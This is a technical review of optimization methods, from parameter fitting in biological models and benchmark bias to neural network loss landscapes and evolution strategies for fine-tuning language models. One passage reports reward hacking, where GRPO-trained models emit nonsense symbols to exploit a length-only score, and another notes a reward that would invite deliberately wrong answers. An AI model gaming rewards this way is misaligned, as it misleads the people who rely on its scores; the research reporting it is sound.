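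A larger h reduces the effect of the solver's errors but introduces another error, because the slope changes between θ and θ + h. In this example h = 0.01 works well, with an error of about 0.005 from the curvature and at most 0.0002 from the solver. But the best value varies with the model and the parameter, and Raue and colleagues found no general rule for choosing it. On the larger model, small values of h gave erratic derivatives and large values gave systematically wrong ones, while the sensitivity equations gave stable, correct ones.

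If this diagnosis is right, switching to a swarm because descent keeps stopping in different places does not fix the underlying problem. More accurate derivatives would remove the false minima and make each descent faster. Kreutz reports that a later study partly disputed the case against finite differences, at least when the user normalises the data first. It is unclear how often inaccurate derivatives explain the difficulties in other published models.

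All 15 methods ran with default settings, which Raue and colleagues chose to avoid favouring any method and because a user facing a new problem does not know the best settings in advance. But stochastic methods have many settings that affect their results, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned swarm would do. Kreutz argues that any tuning should count towards a method's running time. This seems right, and it would offset part of the benefit of tuning. Raue and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should expect methods without derivatives to match methods that use them. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for using exact derivatives than against exploring widely.

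### Combining global search with descent

Hybrid methods combine global search with local descent. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues proposed a form of scatter search, which keeps a small reference set, typically no more than 20 points, chosen for low loss or for being far from the others. It combines these points to produce new candidates and starts local descents only from promising candidates that are not too close to earlier ones. If the points in the set come to have nearly equal losses, the method replaces them with more scattered ones, since they have probably reached a flat area or gathered in one minimum.

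On the 36-parameter problem, scatter search cut the computing time from two days to a couple of minutes. On a model of how a drug blocks an HIV enzyme, with 20 unknowns, it found a better fit in fewer than 1,500 simulations than simulated annealing had found in three million. The parameters remained uncertain, and more searching would not have settled them. Two runs with almost the same loss gave values of about 8,800 and 690 for one reaction rate, because a change in another parameter could almost exactly compensate for the difference.

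The third example from Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues is less convincing as evidence against local methods. The local methods all failed, but they started every reaction rate at 0.5 in a search region from 0 to 1, and all five rates in the best fit were below 0.0003. A start drawn on a logarithmic scale would have been much more likely to fall near the answer, and their scatter search included an option to draw its initial points that way.

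Broader comparisons also tend to favour hybrids. Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues chose scatter search partly because of a review that tested global solvers on more than 1,000 problems. In that review, a scatter-search solver performed best among the stochastic solvers, and best overall on problems where solvers could use only function values. Kreutz reports that a 2018 study of large biological models by Villaverde and colleagues found that multi-start descent often succeeds, but that a hybrid of scatter search and gradient-based descent did better on average.

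Each side of this dispute has mostly tested its own methods. Banga co-wrote the 2003, 2006 and 2018 comparisons and helped develop the scatter-search hybrid, while Kreutz co-wrote the study by Raue and colleagues, whose group distributes software for multi-start descent. The results may still be right, but developers know how to get the best from their own programs and tend to choose problems on which older methods struggle. In a review, Kreutz concludes that the field has no consensus about which method to use.

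### The most recent comparisons

Researchers still routinely use multi-start. *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* (2025) fits each candidate model with a bounded version of L-BFGS from 1,000 starting points, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling on a logarithmic scale.

*Practical Algebraic Parameter Estimation for Noisy Data via Gaussian Process Regression* (Bassik, Demin and Ovchinnikov, 2026) compares two kinds of global search, both with local refinement, and a method that hardly needs a search. The comparison used 1,250 data sets from 25 systems of differential equations at five noise levels, with ten sets of true parameters for each combination. A run succeeded if it recovered, to within 10%, every parameter and starting value that the data could in principle determine.

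| Method | Success rate, all noise levels | Success rate, highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic method with local refinement | 88.5% | 65.2% |
| Scatter search with local refinement | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| Differential evolution with local refinement | 79.1% | 56.4% |

The algebraic method estimates the derivatives of the measured curves over time and solves for the parameters directly. For example, take the equation x′ = ax² + b, and suppose the data give x = 1, x′ = 1 and x″ = 1.2 at time zero. Differentiating the equation gives x″ = 2axx′, so a = 0.6, and the original equation then gives b = 0.4. The method doesn't minimise a loss until the final refinement, so there are no local minima to avoid before then. Reformulating the problem removed much of the difficulty, as it did with the sine waves in the first section.

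The ranking of the two global searches deserves more weight than the small lead of the algebraic method, which Bassik and colleagues developed. Each system contributes 4% of the data sets, so a single system could account for the whole gap of 3.5 percentage points. All the data sets were also simulated, with 750 time points each, from models whose equations were exactly right. Kreutz warns that results on simulated data may not carry over to real experiments, where the data have systematic errors and the fitted model often turns out to be wrong.

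When derivatives are unavailable and evaluations are few, the choice is mainly among global methods. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, allowed 1,200 evaluations for most problems. With 30 variables, that is enough for only 38 finite-difference gradients. This budget was also too small to find the global minimum of a shifted and rotated Rastrigin function in 30 dimensions. The best method, Ambrosini's own combination of CMA-ES and differential evolution, typically ended at a loss of 170, when the minimum is 0. Users with so few evaluations can expect global search to improve their current design rather than find the best possible one.

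The best method changed from problem to problem. Ambrosini's combination came first on every shifted and rotated function in 30 dimensions. On a model of an office building with 22 variables, four of them yes-or-no choices, it ranked eighth or ninth of 11, and versions of differential evolution led. Ambrosini suggests that CMA-ES is poorly suited to the jumps these choices cause because it samples from a smooth distribution. The ranking also depended on when the run stopped. On the building problem, a modified particle swarm led for the first half of the run before differential evolution overtook it.

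The time per evaluation also mattered. In a test on a curved concrete roof with 85 variables, each evaluation took about 0.4 seconds and each run 15 minutes. RBFOpt fits a simple approximation to all earlier results and uses it to choose the next point. Fitting the approximation took most of its time, so it completed only 418 evaluations, while CMA-ES completed about 2,300. After 418 evaluations, RBFOpt had the better design, with a maximum sag of 1.90 cm compared with 2.47 cm for CMA-ES. After 15 minutes, CMA-ES had reached 0.70 cm. If each evaluation had taken several minutes, RBFOpt's extra computation would hardly have mattered.

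### Test functions that reward the wrong methods

Researchers who propose a new metaheuristic usually support it with results on artificial functions. Many of these functions, like the plain Rastrigin function, favour methods biased towards the centre of the search region. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, Kůdela (2023) tested 90 methods for this bias. He ran each method on 13 functions in 30 dimensions, then again after shifting every function by 10% of the region's width. The shift barely changes the difficulty, so a method without this bias should do about equally well both times.

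For 47 of the 90 methods, the typical error was more than ten times as large after the shift. One of them, the Runge–Kutta optimizer, solved the centred Rastrigin function to within 10⁻⁸ but had an average error of 30 on the shifted version. The earliest biased method dated from 2012, and most of the recent methods Kůdela tested were biased. Standard versions of particle swarms, simulated annealing, evolution strategies and differential evolution passed the test.

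Passing shows only that a method has no such bias, not that it gets close to the global minimum. Differential evolution passed with an average error of 398 on the Rastrigin function both before and after the shift. L-SHADE, a more recent version that adapts its own settings, had an error of about 11 both times.

This can badly mislead a user. In Ambrosini's tests, Harris hawks optimization, one of the methods that failed Kůdela's test, ranked first of 11 on the original functions in 30 dimensions and last after Ambrosini shifted and rotated them. Its typical loss on the Rastrigin function rose from 10.5 to 339. Even a sound method may look better than it should when the minimum is central. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) reports that CMA-ES variants, including variants biased towards the edges, did best when the minimum was at the centre.

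Rotating the test functions addresses a different bias. Some methods search mainly along the coordinate axes, which helps them greatly on separable functions. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) recommends checking for both kinds of bias, and notes that newer test collections shift their functions and rotate an increasing number of them.

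Even a shifted and rotated test function differs from a real fitting problem. Kreutz recommends comparing methods on many real models with experimental data, and fixing all settings before seeing any results. Kreutz lists 15 choices that can change the outcome, including the parameter scale, the accuracy of the equation solver and the stopping rule. By 2019 a public collection of 20 suitable problems existed. Kreutz regards a comparison on a single model as no more than a case report. That description fits the 2003 result on 36 parameters, and the study by Raue and colleagues used only two models.

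## Does neural network training get stuck in local minima?

Most of the fitting problems in the last section had around a hundred parameters or fewer. Large language models have billions, and if bad minima multiplied with the number of parameters as they do on the Rastrigin function, nobody could train such a model by descent. The worry that training gets stuck assumes that the loss has many local minima, that some have a much higher loss than others, and that gradient training ends in the bad ones. Neural network losses do have many minima, and some small networks have bad ones that trap most runs. In large networks, there is little evidence that descent ends in minima much worse than the best ones.

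### Reordering the hidden units

A hidden unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, applies a simple nonlinear function φ and passes on the result. A network with one layer of m hidden units computes

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x),

where wᵢ contains the weights into unit i and aᵢ is the weight out of it. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Exchanging the weights of two units therefore moves the network to a different point in parameter space without changing any output. There are m! orders, so a minimum with m different units belongs to a set of m! equivalent minima. Ten units give 3.6 million of them.

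Transformers, the networks behind language models, have the same symmetry. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small GPT-2-style models with six layers of 2,048 such units each. Reordering the units within each layer gives about 10^35,365 equivalent networks. Transformers also have continuous symmetries, such as rotating the vectors that pass between layers and adjusting the weights to compensate. Their minima therefore form connected surfaces as well as separate copies.

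These copies do not make the search harder, because they are all equally good and a run needs to reach only one. The Rastrigin function, by contrast, has only one global minimum.

The copies do make the loss nonconvex. Suppose a network max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) has to learn the function |x|. It fits perfectly with weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Halfway between them, both weights are zero and so is every output. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the loss is half the mean squared error, the loss there is 0.5. Every path between the two minima must rise to at least 0.25, because w₁ has to pass through zero, where the remaining unit can fit only one side of |x|.

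### Bad minima in small networks

Some networks have local minima with higher loss than the global minimum. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained small two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a target network with k hidden units. A perfect solution always existed, and they computed the loss exactly for normally distributed inputs, so limited data and gradient noise could not cause failures. For each combination of trained and target network sizes up to 20 units, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a bad minimum.

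| Units in the target | Same number of units | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

With 20 units in both networks, 94% of runs failed. Safran and Shamir used a computer-assisted proof to confirm that nearly all the stopping points lay next to true local minima, so the failures were not unfinished runs or saddle points. In the six-unit case, all three failed runs reached the same minimum apart from the order of the units. Five units nearly matched five of the target's units, and the sixth pointed away from the target's remaining unit.

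The average loss at these minima was between 0.02 and 0.033. The best constant prediction has a loss of about 1.0 with six target units and 3.4 with 20, so the bad minima leave only about 2.4% and 1% of the variation unexplained, respectively. This error matters when an application needs an exact solution, but many applications could tolerate it.

Adding units works much better here than restarting. With 18 target units, a 99% chance of success takes 44 random starts if the network also has 18 units, five if it has 19, and probably only one if it has 20. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) helps to explain this by proving that, for several families of symmetric bad minima, adding one or two units turns the minima into saddle points, which descent can escape.

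Experiments on image recognition also suggest that width helps. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, trained 1,000 networks at each of several widths to recognise handwritten digits. With 25 hidden units, some runs ended with much worse losses than others. The spread shrank as the width rose to 500, even after they rescaled the losses to make the widths comparable. The lowest training loss also became a less useful goal as width rose, because training loss became a less reliable guide to loss on new images. The correlation between the two fell from 0.76 to 0.41.

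### The saddle-point argument

In 2014, two groups used the physics of random systems to explain why bad minima might be rare in large networks. A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is a minimum only if the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each of N directions, independently, the chance that it curved up in all of them would be 1 in 2^N. That is about one in 1,000 for ten directions and one in 10³⁰ for 100.

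In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) make a more careful version of this argument using results about random Gaussian functions. At the stationary points of these functions, the share of directions that curve downwards rises with the loss. Stationary points far above the global minimum are therefore almost always saddle points, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum. The researchers found a similar relation between loss and curvature in a small network trained on shrunken images, although the curvatures did not follow the predicted distribution exactly.

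Descent can end in a bad minimum even when most stationary points are saddles. On the ten-dimensional Rastrigin function, more than 99.7% of stationary points are saddles and only about 0.16% are minima, yet descent from a random start almost always ends in a bad minimum. Descent normally doesn't stop at saddles, so the result depends on how good the minima are. The Rastrigin function differs from a random Gaussian function in this respect, so the argument depends on whether a network's loss resembles the Gaussian one.

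Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive such a resemblance. They wrote the network's output as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output, and showed that the loss then has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet. In a large spin glass, minima outside a narrow band just above the global minimum are exponentially rare. The derivation treats the inputs on different paths as independent, although each real input feeds many paths. It also assumes that every path is equally likely to be active and that many weights are redundant. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the analysis to other types of hidden unit but described the original assumptions as very strong. The theory suggests why large networks might have few bad minima, but does not prove that real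 ones do.

Saddles can still delay training. On x² − y², gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2 at each step, so it needs 76 steps to get from y = 10⁻⁶ to y = 1. If the downward curvature is 100 times weaker, it needs about 6,900 steps. During that time the loss hardly changes, so a user could easily mistake the saddle for a minimum.

### Paths between separately trained networks

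More direct evidence comes from measuring the loss along a path between two trained networks. The barrier on a path is the most that the loss rises above a straight-line blend of the losses at the path's two ends. Two networks trained from different random starts usually have a high barrier on the straight path between them, but much of it comes from the symmetries. Theus and colleagues reordered and rotated one network to match the other as closely as possible before connecting them. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) then allowed the path one bend and trained its position to keep the loss low. The table gives results for small GPT-2 models trained on a collection of books. Its last column converts each barrier into the factor by which the typical probability of the correct next token falls.

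| Path | Study | Barrier | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, no matching | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 77 |
| Straight, after reordering | Theus and colleagues | 1.58 | 4.9 |
| Straight, after using all the symmetries | Theus and colleagues | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| One bend, after using all the symmetries | Zhang and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Extra units can open such a path. Adding a third unit to the network that learned |x| gives the weights (1, −1, 0). Gradually moving weight from the first unit to the third leads to (0, −1, 1) without changing the output, because the two units' contributions always add up to max(0, x). Moving weight from the second unit to the first, and then from the third to the second, leads to (−1, 1, 0). The original two units have now been exchanged, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout.

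Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for wide networks with one hidden layer. For several common optimizers, the zero-loss solutions that satisfy the optimizer's limit on weight size form a single connected set. They also construct a two-unit network in which every path between the solutions favoured by two different optimizers reaches a loss of at least 0.5.

Width also matters in experiments. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first method to join networks by reordering alone succeeded only when they were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averaging two sufficiently wide networks gives a model that works as well as the originals, even without reordering.

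These paths suggest that separate training runs end in different parts of one large low region, rather than in isolated pits. They don't rule out a much lower region elsewhere. Descent also wouldn't necessarily find such a path, since Zhang and colleagues had to train its bend. Their language models were also small, with at most about 50 million parameters.

### What language model training shows

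A training run for a large language model normally ends when it has used its planned data, even if the loss is still falling, so it need not end at a minimum of any kind. A more useful test of whether training gets stuck is whether some runs do much worse than others that differ only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

Neural network training seldom gets stuck in local minima. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and finds that training is highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports almost the same final loss from five seeds of a 111-million-parameter model, except in runs that kept the learning rate constant at its highest setting, where the loss sometimes jumped and did not fully recover. In *Effective Learning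 Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), changing the seed of a 124-million-parameter model changed the training loss by about 0.011 to 0.016 on average. Restarting such a run and keeping the best result would lower the loss very little for the computation required. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) finds that small models with equal losses can still behave differently.

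The runs could all have reached similar losses without finding the lowest one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer, had a loss of 3.51, while one trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, reached 3.48. The AdamW run had therefore not reached the lowest loss available, but it may have been progressing slowly rather than stuck in a bad minimum.

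Training sometimes stalls on a particular task. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a transformer learned the first and last digits of an eight-digit product but never the fourth through seventh. The loss on those digits plateaued although they still produced gradients. The paper suggests that the model was stuck in a local optimum that lacked the necessary links between distant digits. Adding another training objective solved the problem. The plateau alone can't show whether the model was at a minimum or near a saddle point.

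*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to the way the calculation is laid out. A network with only 321 parameters that applied the same local rule at every position learned multiplication and remained accurate on numbers 683 times longer than those it had trained on.

Some apparent minima may not be minima. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes channels in which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along these channels, the incoming weights of two hidden units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. The two units then compute a difference divided by a small number, which approaches the derivative of a single unit. In regression problems, common gradient methods often entered these channels, and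 the result looked like a flat minimum unless examined closely.

### Flat in most directions, steep in a few

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in random directions. They measured the share of test answers that were correct or safe, rather than the training loss. The scores stayed nearly the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left its safety score unchanged when the typical change to each weight was 0.01.

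They then used gradients to find the most damaging direction. Every score collapsed along it at the smallest distance they tested. Both results can be true because the model has so many weights. Randomly changing 7 billion weights by about 0.01 each moves the model a total distance of roughly 840, but typically only 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance. The worst-case change moves it the full distance along a single harmful direction, about 80,000 times as far.

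Chen and colleagues found that measures based on the model's probabilities still changed smoothly inside the flat regions, so these regions are not basins of attraction in the sense used so far. A model can become less confident without changing whether its final answer is right. Their results show how robust a trained model is to random changes, but not whether its training loss is at a minimum.

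### Mini-batch noise and temperature

Large-scale training estimates each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. The resulting noise sometimes moves the weights to a point with higher loss, as temperature does in simulated annealing.

The resemblance is close for a single weight θ with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature. Let η be the learning rate and σ² the variance of the gradient's error. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh and adds a random error of variance η²σ². If ηh is small, the variance of θ settles at about ησ²/(2h). Annealing at temperature T would give a variance of T/h, so the noise acts like a temperature of ησ²/2. Larger batches, which reduce σ², and smaller learning rates both lower this temperature. People normally reduce the learning rate during training, which resembles cooling, and *Straight to Zero* recommends reducing it steadily to zero.

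With many weights, mini-batch noise no longer acts like annealing, which has the same temperature in every direction. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that mini-batch noise is stronger where the loss curves more steeply. If the noise variance σ² is proportional to the curvature h, a direction with curvature 100 has 100 times the temperature of one with curvature 1, and the weights spread equally far in both. Annealing would let them spread ten times as far in the flatter direction. Results such as Hajek's theorem therefore do not carry over to mini-batch training.

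The noise in mini-batch descent also depends on where the weights are. If the network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero and the noise disappears. At a bad minimum, the gradients average to zero but those of individual examples generally don't, so the noise continues and may help training escape. Simulated annealing lacks this advantage. In a test by Choromanska and colleagues on a subset of the handwritten digits, mini-batch descent did at least as well as simulated annealing.

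### Why quasi-Newton methods suit some networks

The same noise makes quasi-Newton methods difficult to use on large models. BFGS estimates curvature from the change in the gradient over a step. Suppose the curvature is 1 and the step is 0.001, so the true change in the gradient is 0.001. If each mini-batch gradient has an error of 0.01, the measured change has an error of about 0.014. The curvature estimate is therefore 1 plus or minus 14, and is often negative. Computing both gradients on the same mini-batch would cancel most of the error, but this requires an extra gradient computation at every step and gives the curvature for that mini-batch only.

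Memory is another obstacle. At four bytes per number, L-BFGS with ten stored pairs of vectors needs 560 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. AdamW needs 56 gigabytes, because it keeps only two running averages for each weight. Newer optimizers such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use more of the structure of each weight matrix than AdamW does, without building the full matrix that BFGS uses.

Dauphin and colleagues also object that methods based on curvature handle saddles badly. On x² − y², Newton's method goes from (1, 0.1) straight to the saddle at the origin. Their own method divides the gradient by the absolute value of the curvature, so it goes to (0, 0.2) and continues away from the saddle. Their claim that BFGS cannot escape saddles seems too strong, because BFGS keeps its matrix positive definite and so its steps always point downhill. From (0, 0.1), those steps lead away from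 the origin.

Quasi-Newton methods are much more useful for physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation. Their loss measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at chosen points. These networks are often small, and if the points stay fixed, the gradient has no sampling noise. Training commonly starts with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and finishes with L-BFGS.

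The main difficulty in training physics-informed networks may be poor conditioning rather than local minima. As a simpler example, suppose the solution of u″ = f is a sum of terms aₖ sin kx, for k from 1 to 10. Differentiating twice multiplies each term by −k², so the curvature of the squared error with respect to aₖ is proportional to k⁴. The loss is convex and has a single minimum, but its condition number is 10,000. With a step length suited to the steepest direction, gradient descent takes about 23,000 steps to reduce the error in the slowest coefficient tenfold. With 100 terms, it takes about 230 million. BFGS with an exact line search would solve the ten-term problem in ten steps. Real physics-informed networks are not linear in their weights and can also have bad minima, but the example shows that training can stall even when there are no bad minima.

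### What blind search would cost

Descent works well on large networks, which raises the question of whether good solutions are common. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing a trained network at random from the distribution used to set its initial weights. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimated a chance of one in 10^360,000,000. This is equivalent to each weight independently having a one in 400 billion chance of taking a suitable value.

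A draw counts as a success if its predictions differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average, and if every network on the straight line between the two also stays that close. To estimate the size of this region, Scherlis and Belrose chose random directions from the trained weights and measured how far they could go in each before leaving it. A few long directions account for almost all the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. They therefore sampled flatter directions more often and corrected for the bias, which raised the estimate considerably. The estimate is probably still too low, and they do not know by how much.

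The definition is also strict, because it excludes equivalent networks with reordered units and different networks that are equally good. Counting all 10^35,365 orderings of the units in the GPT-2 model would remove only 35,365 of the 360 million zeros in the odds. The volume grows roughly as the tolerance to the power n/2 for n parameters, so allowing a difference of 1 nat would still leave about 330 million zeros. Nobody knows how much the odds would improve if any network with an equally low loss counted.

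Descent can easily reach good networks even when they are this rare, because the set of starting points that lead to them is far larger than the region they occupy. Zhang and colleagues trained models of similar size in 15,000 gradient steps. The rarity estimate does not apply to random search near trained weights.

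## Random and population search over neural network weights

Random weights practically never make a working language model, but a search can start from weights that gradient descent has already trained, as when developers fine-tune a pretrained model for a particular task. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring answers more likely. Since 2025, several groups have replaced the gradient steps with an evolution strategy or random guessing, and have often matched reinforcement learning. These methods may be escaping local minima of the loss (here, the negative of the score) that trap gradient training, or good solutions may be so common around a pretrained model that almost any search finds one.

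### From millions of weights to billions

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning on games and control tasks. The networks in this line of work had at most a few million weights, and most researchers thought the method would not scale to billions. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 analysis in which the difficulty of searching over weights grew with the square of their number. It also says that earlier studies used populations of 10,000 or more, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440 for Salimans and colleagues.

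Qiu and colleagues used a population of only 30 and changed every weight of seven Qwen and Llama models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. In the main task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 for 950. They compared the evolution strategy with two forms of reinforcement learning, GRPO and PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, while PPO usually trains a second network to predict the scores. All methods used the same number of training evaluations.

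The evolution strategy performed best on every model. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. It also used the same settings throughout, while each reinforcement learning run had its own small search over settings.

Later studies found much stronger results for GRPO on some models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution strategy code on two models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, also tested both methods. The table gives Countdown accuracy for the models that more than one of these studies used.

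| Model | Study | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Gan and Isola | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Gan and Isola | 27.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 32.5% | 60.5% |
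| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Gan and Isola | 32.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gan and Isola | 10.0% | 60.3% |

On four of the five models, GRPO's scores vary more between studies than the evolution strategy's. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, settings or test procedure could explain this. The evolution strategy's large leads on the two smallest Qwen models in the first study therefore probably came partly from a weak GRPO baseline, though Gan and Isola also found large leads on the two largest models in the table. It is still surprising that an evolution strategy with a population of 30 can compete with GRPO.

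Qiu and colleagues also report less reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, with the evolution strategy than with GRPO. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, using a score that depended only on length. With a weak penalty for departing from the original model, or none, GRPO sometimes learned to produce a few nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy never did, although it had no such penalty. They attribute this to the strategy maximising the average score of many perturbed copies of the model, so that a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to the average. This is plausible, but a trick that survives small perturbations would still score well. The evidence is also thin, as it comes from one task and one model, with four runs per setting. A stronger penalty also prevented the problem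 in GRPO.

### Why thirty perturbations can be enough

With 30 perturbations and 4 billion weights, the cosine similarity between an evolution strategy's step and the true gradient is typically about 0.00009, so nearly all of each step is noise. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) explains why the method works anyway.

Each step is α times the average of the N perturbations, weighted by scores that the method has rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In any one weight, this is close to a random number with variance α²/N. Over d weights, the squared length of the step is about α²d/N, whether or not the scores contain useful information. Successive steps point in nearly unrelated directions, so after T steps the squared distance from the start is about

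α²dT/N.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion weights. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps, and they measured 87.28. After 400 steps, 100 on each of four tasks in turn, it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. GRPO moved the weights a total distance of only 1.84.

Like the random weight changes in the last section, this drift is spread so thinly that after 100 steps it is typically 0.0014 along any one direction chosen in advance. If the score depends strongly on that direction, the useful part of each step adds up instead of cancelling, and can reach 0.075, about 55 times the random drift. A small population can therefore succeed when few directions affect the task and the model tolerates drift in the rest, but it would fail if the score depended about equally on all 4 billion directions.

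After 300 steps of training on a single task, the evolution strategy scored higher than GRPO on all four tasks, including Countdown (78.6% against 74.5%) and reading comprehension (88.1% against 86.6%). But the drift continues after the score stops improving, and it can damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with the evolution strategy and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, while the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO.

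Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results when they trained a model on four tasks in turn. Training for 300 steps per task clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, but training for 100 steps did not. After 100 steps on each task, the evolution strategy had reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy raised the model's score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

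The distance formula suggests that evaluating more perturbed models would reduce forgetting. For a given amount of useful progress, which is proportional to αT, the drift is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of perturbed models evaluated. Four times as many evaluations should therefore halve the drift, whether they come from taking more, smaller steps or from using a larger population.

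### Larger populations and training from scratch

Large populations are slow with the standard method because every member needs its own copy of every perturbed weight matrix. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with low-rank perturbations. In the simplest case, they draw two random vectors, a and b, and perturb a matrix M by σabᵀ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The perturbed layer computes

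(M + σabᵀ)u = Mu + σa(b·u)

for an input u. The multiplication by M is the same operation for every member, so a graphics processor can handle it efficiently for the whole population at once, and each member adds only a little work. The final update is a weighted sum of many such perturbations and need not have low rank. For models with billions of weights, this made training with large populations about 100 times faster, up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

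Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, with six layers and weights restricted to 8-bit integers. They varied the population from two to 1,048,576. The largest reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, and the smallest did far worse. A transformer of similar dimensions, trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. This is weak evidence that evolution strategies are better for pretraining, because the two models had different designs and the transformer did not use a modern optimizer such as AdamW. The largest population also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

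Pretraining thus needed a population tens of thousands of times larger than the 30 that sufficed for fine-tuning, even though the model was tiny.

### When the score is the obstacle

An evolution strategy gives up a lot of information if a program can compute gradients with little more computation than an evaluation takes. It has an advantage when gradients are unavailable or awkward, as in the integer model, whose weights can't change by infinitesimal amounts. It can also help when memory is limited. Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights in a setting where GRPO did not fit in memory, because GRPO's optimizer must store extra numbers for every weight. Accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 7% to 33%.

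The score may also depend on several outputs together. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Factual answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

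A reward for agreement alone would have encouraged the model to answer wrongly on purpose and always claim ignorance. With this table, a model that claims ignorance gains nothing from a wrong answer.

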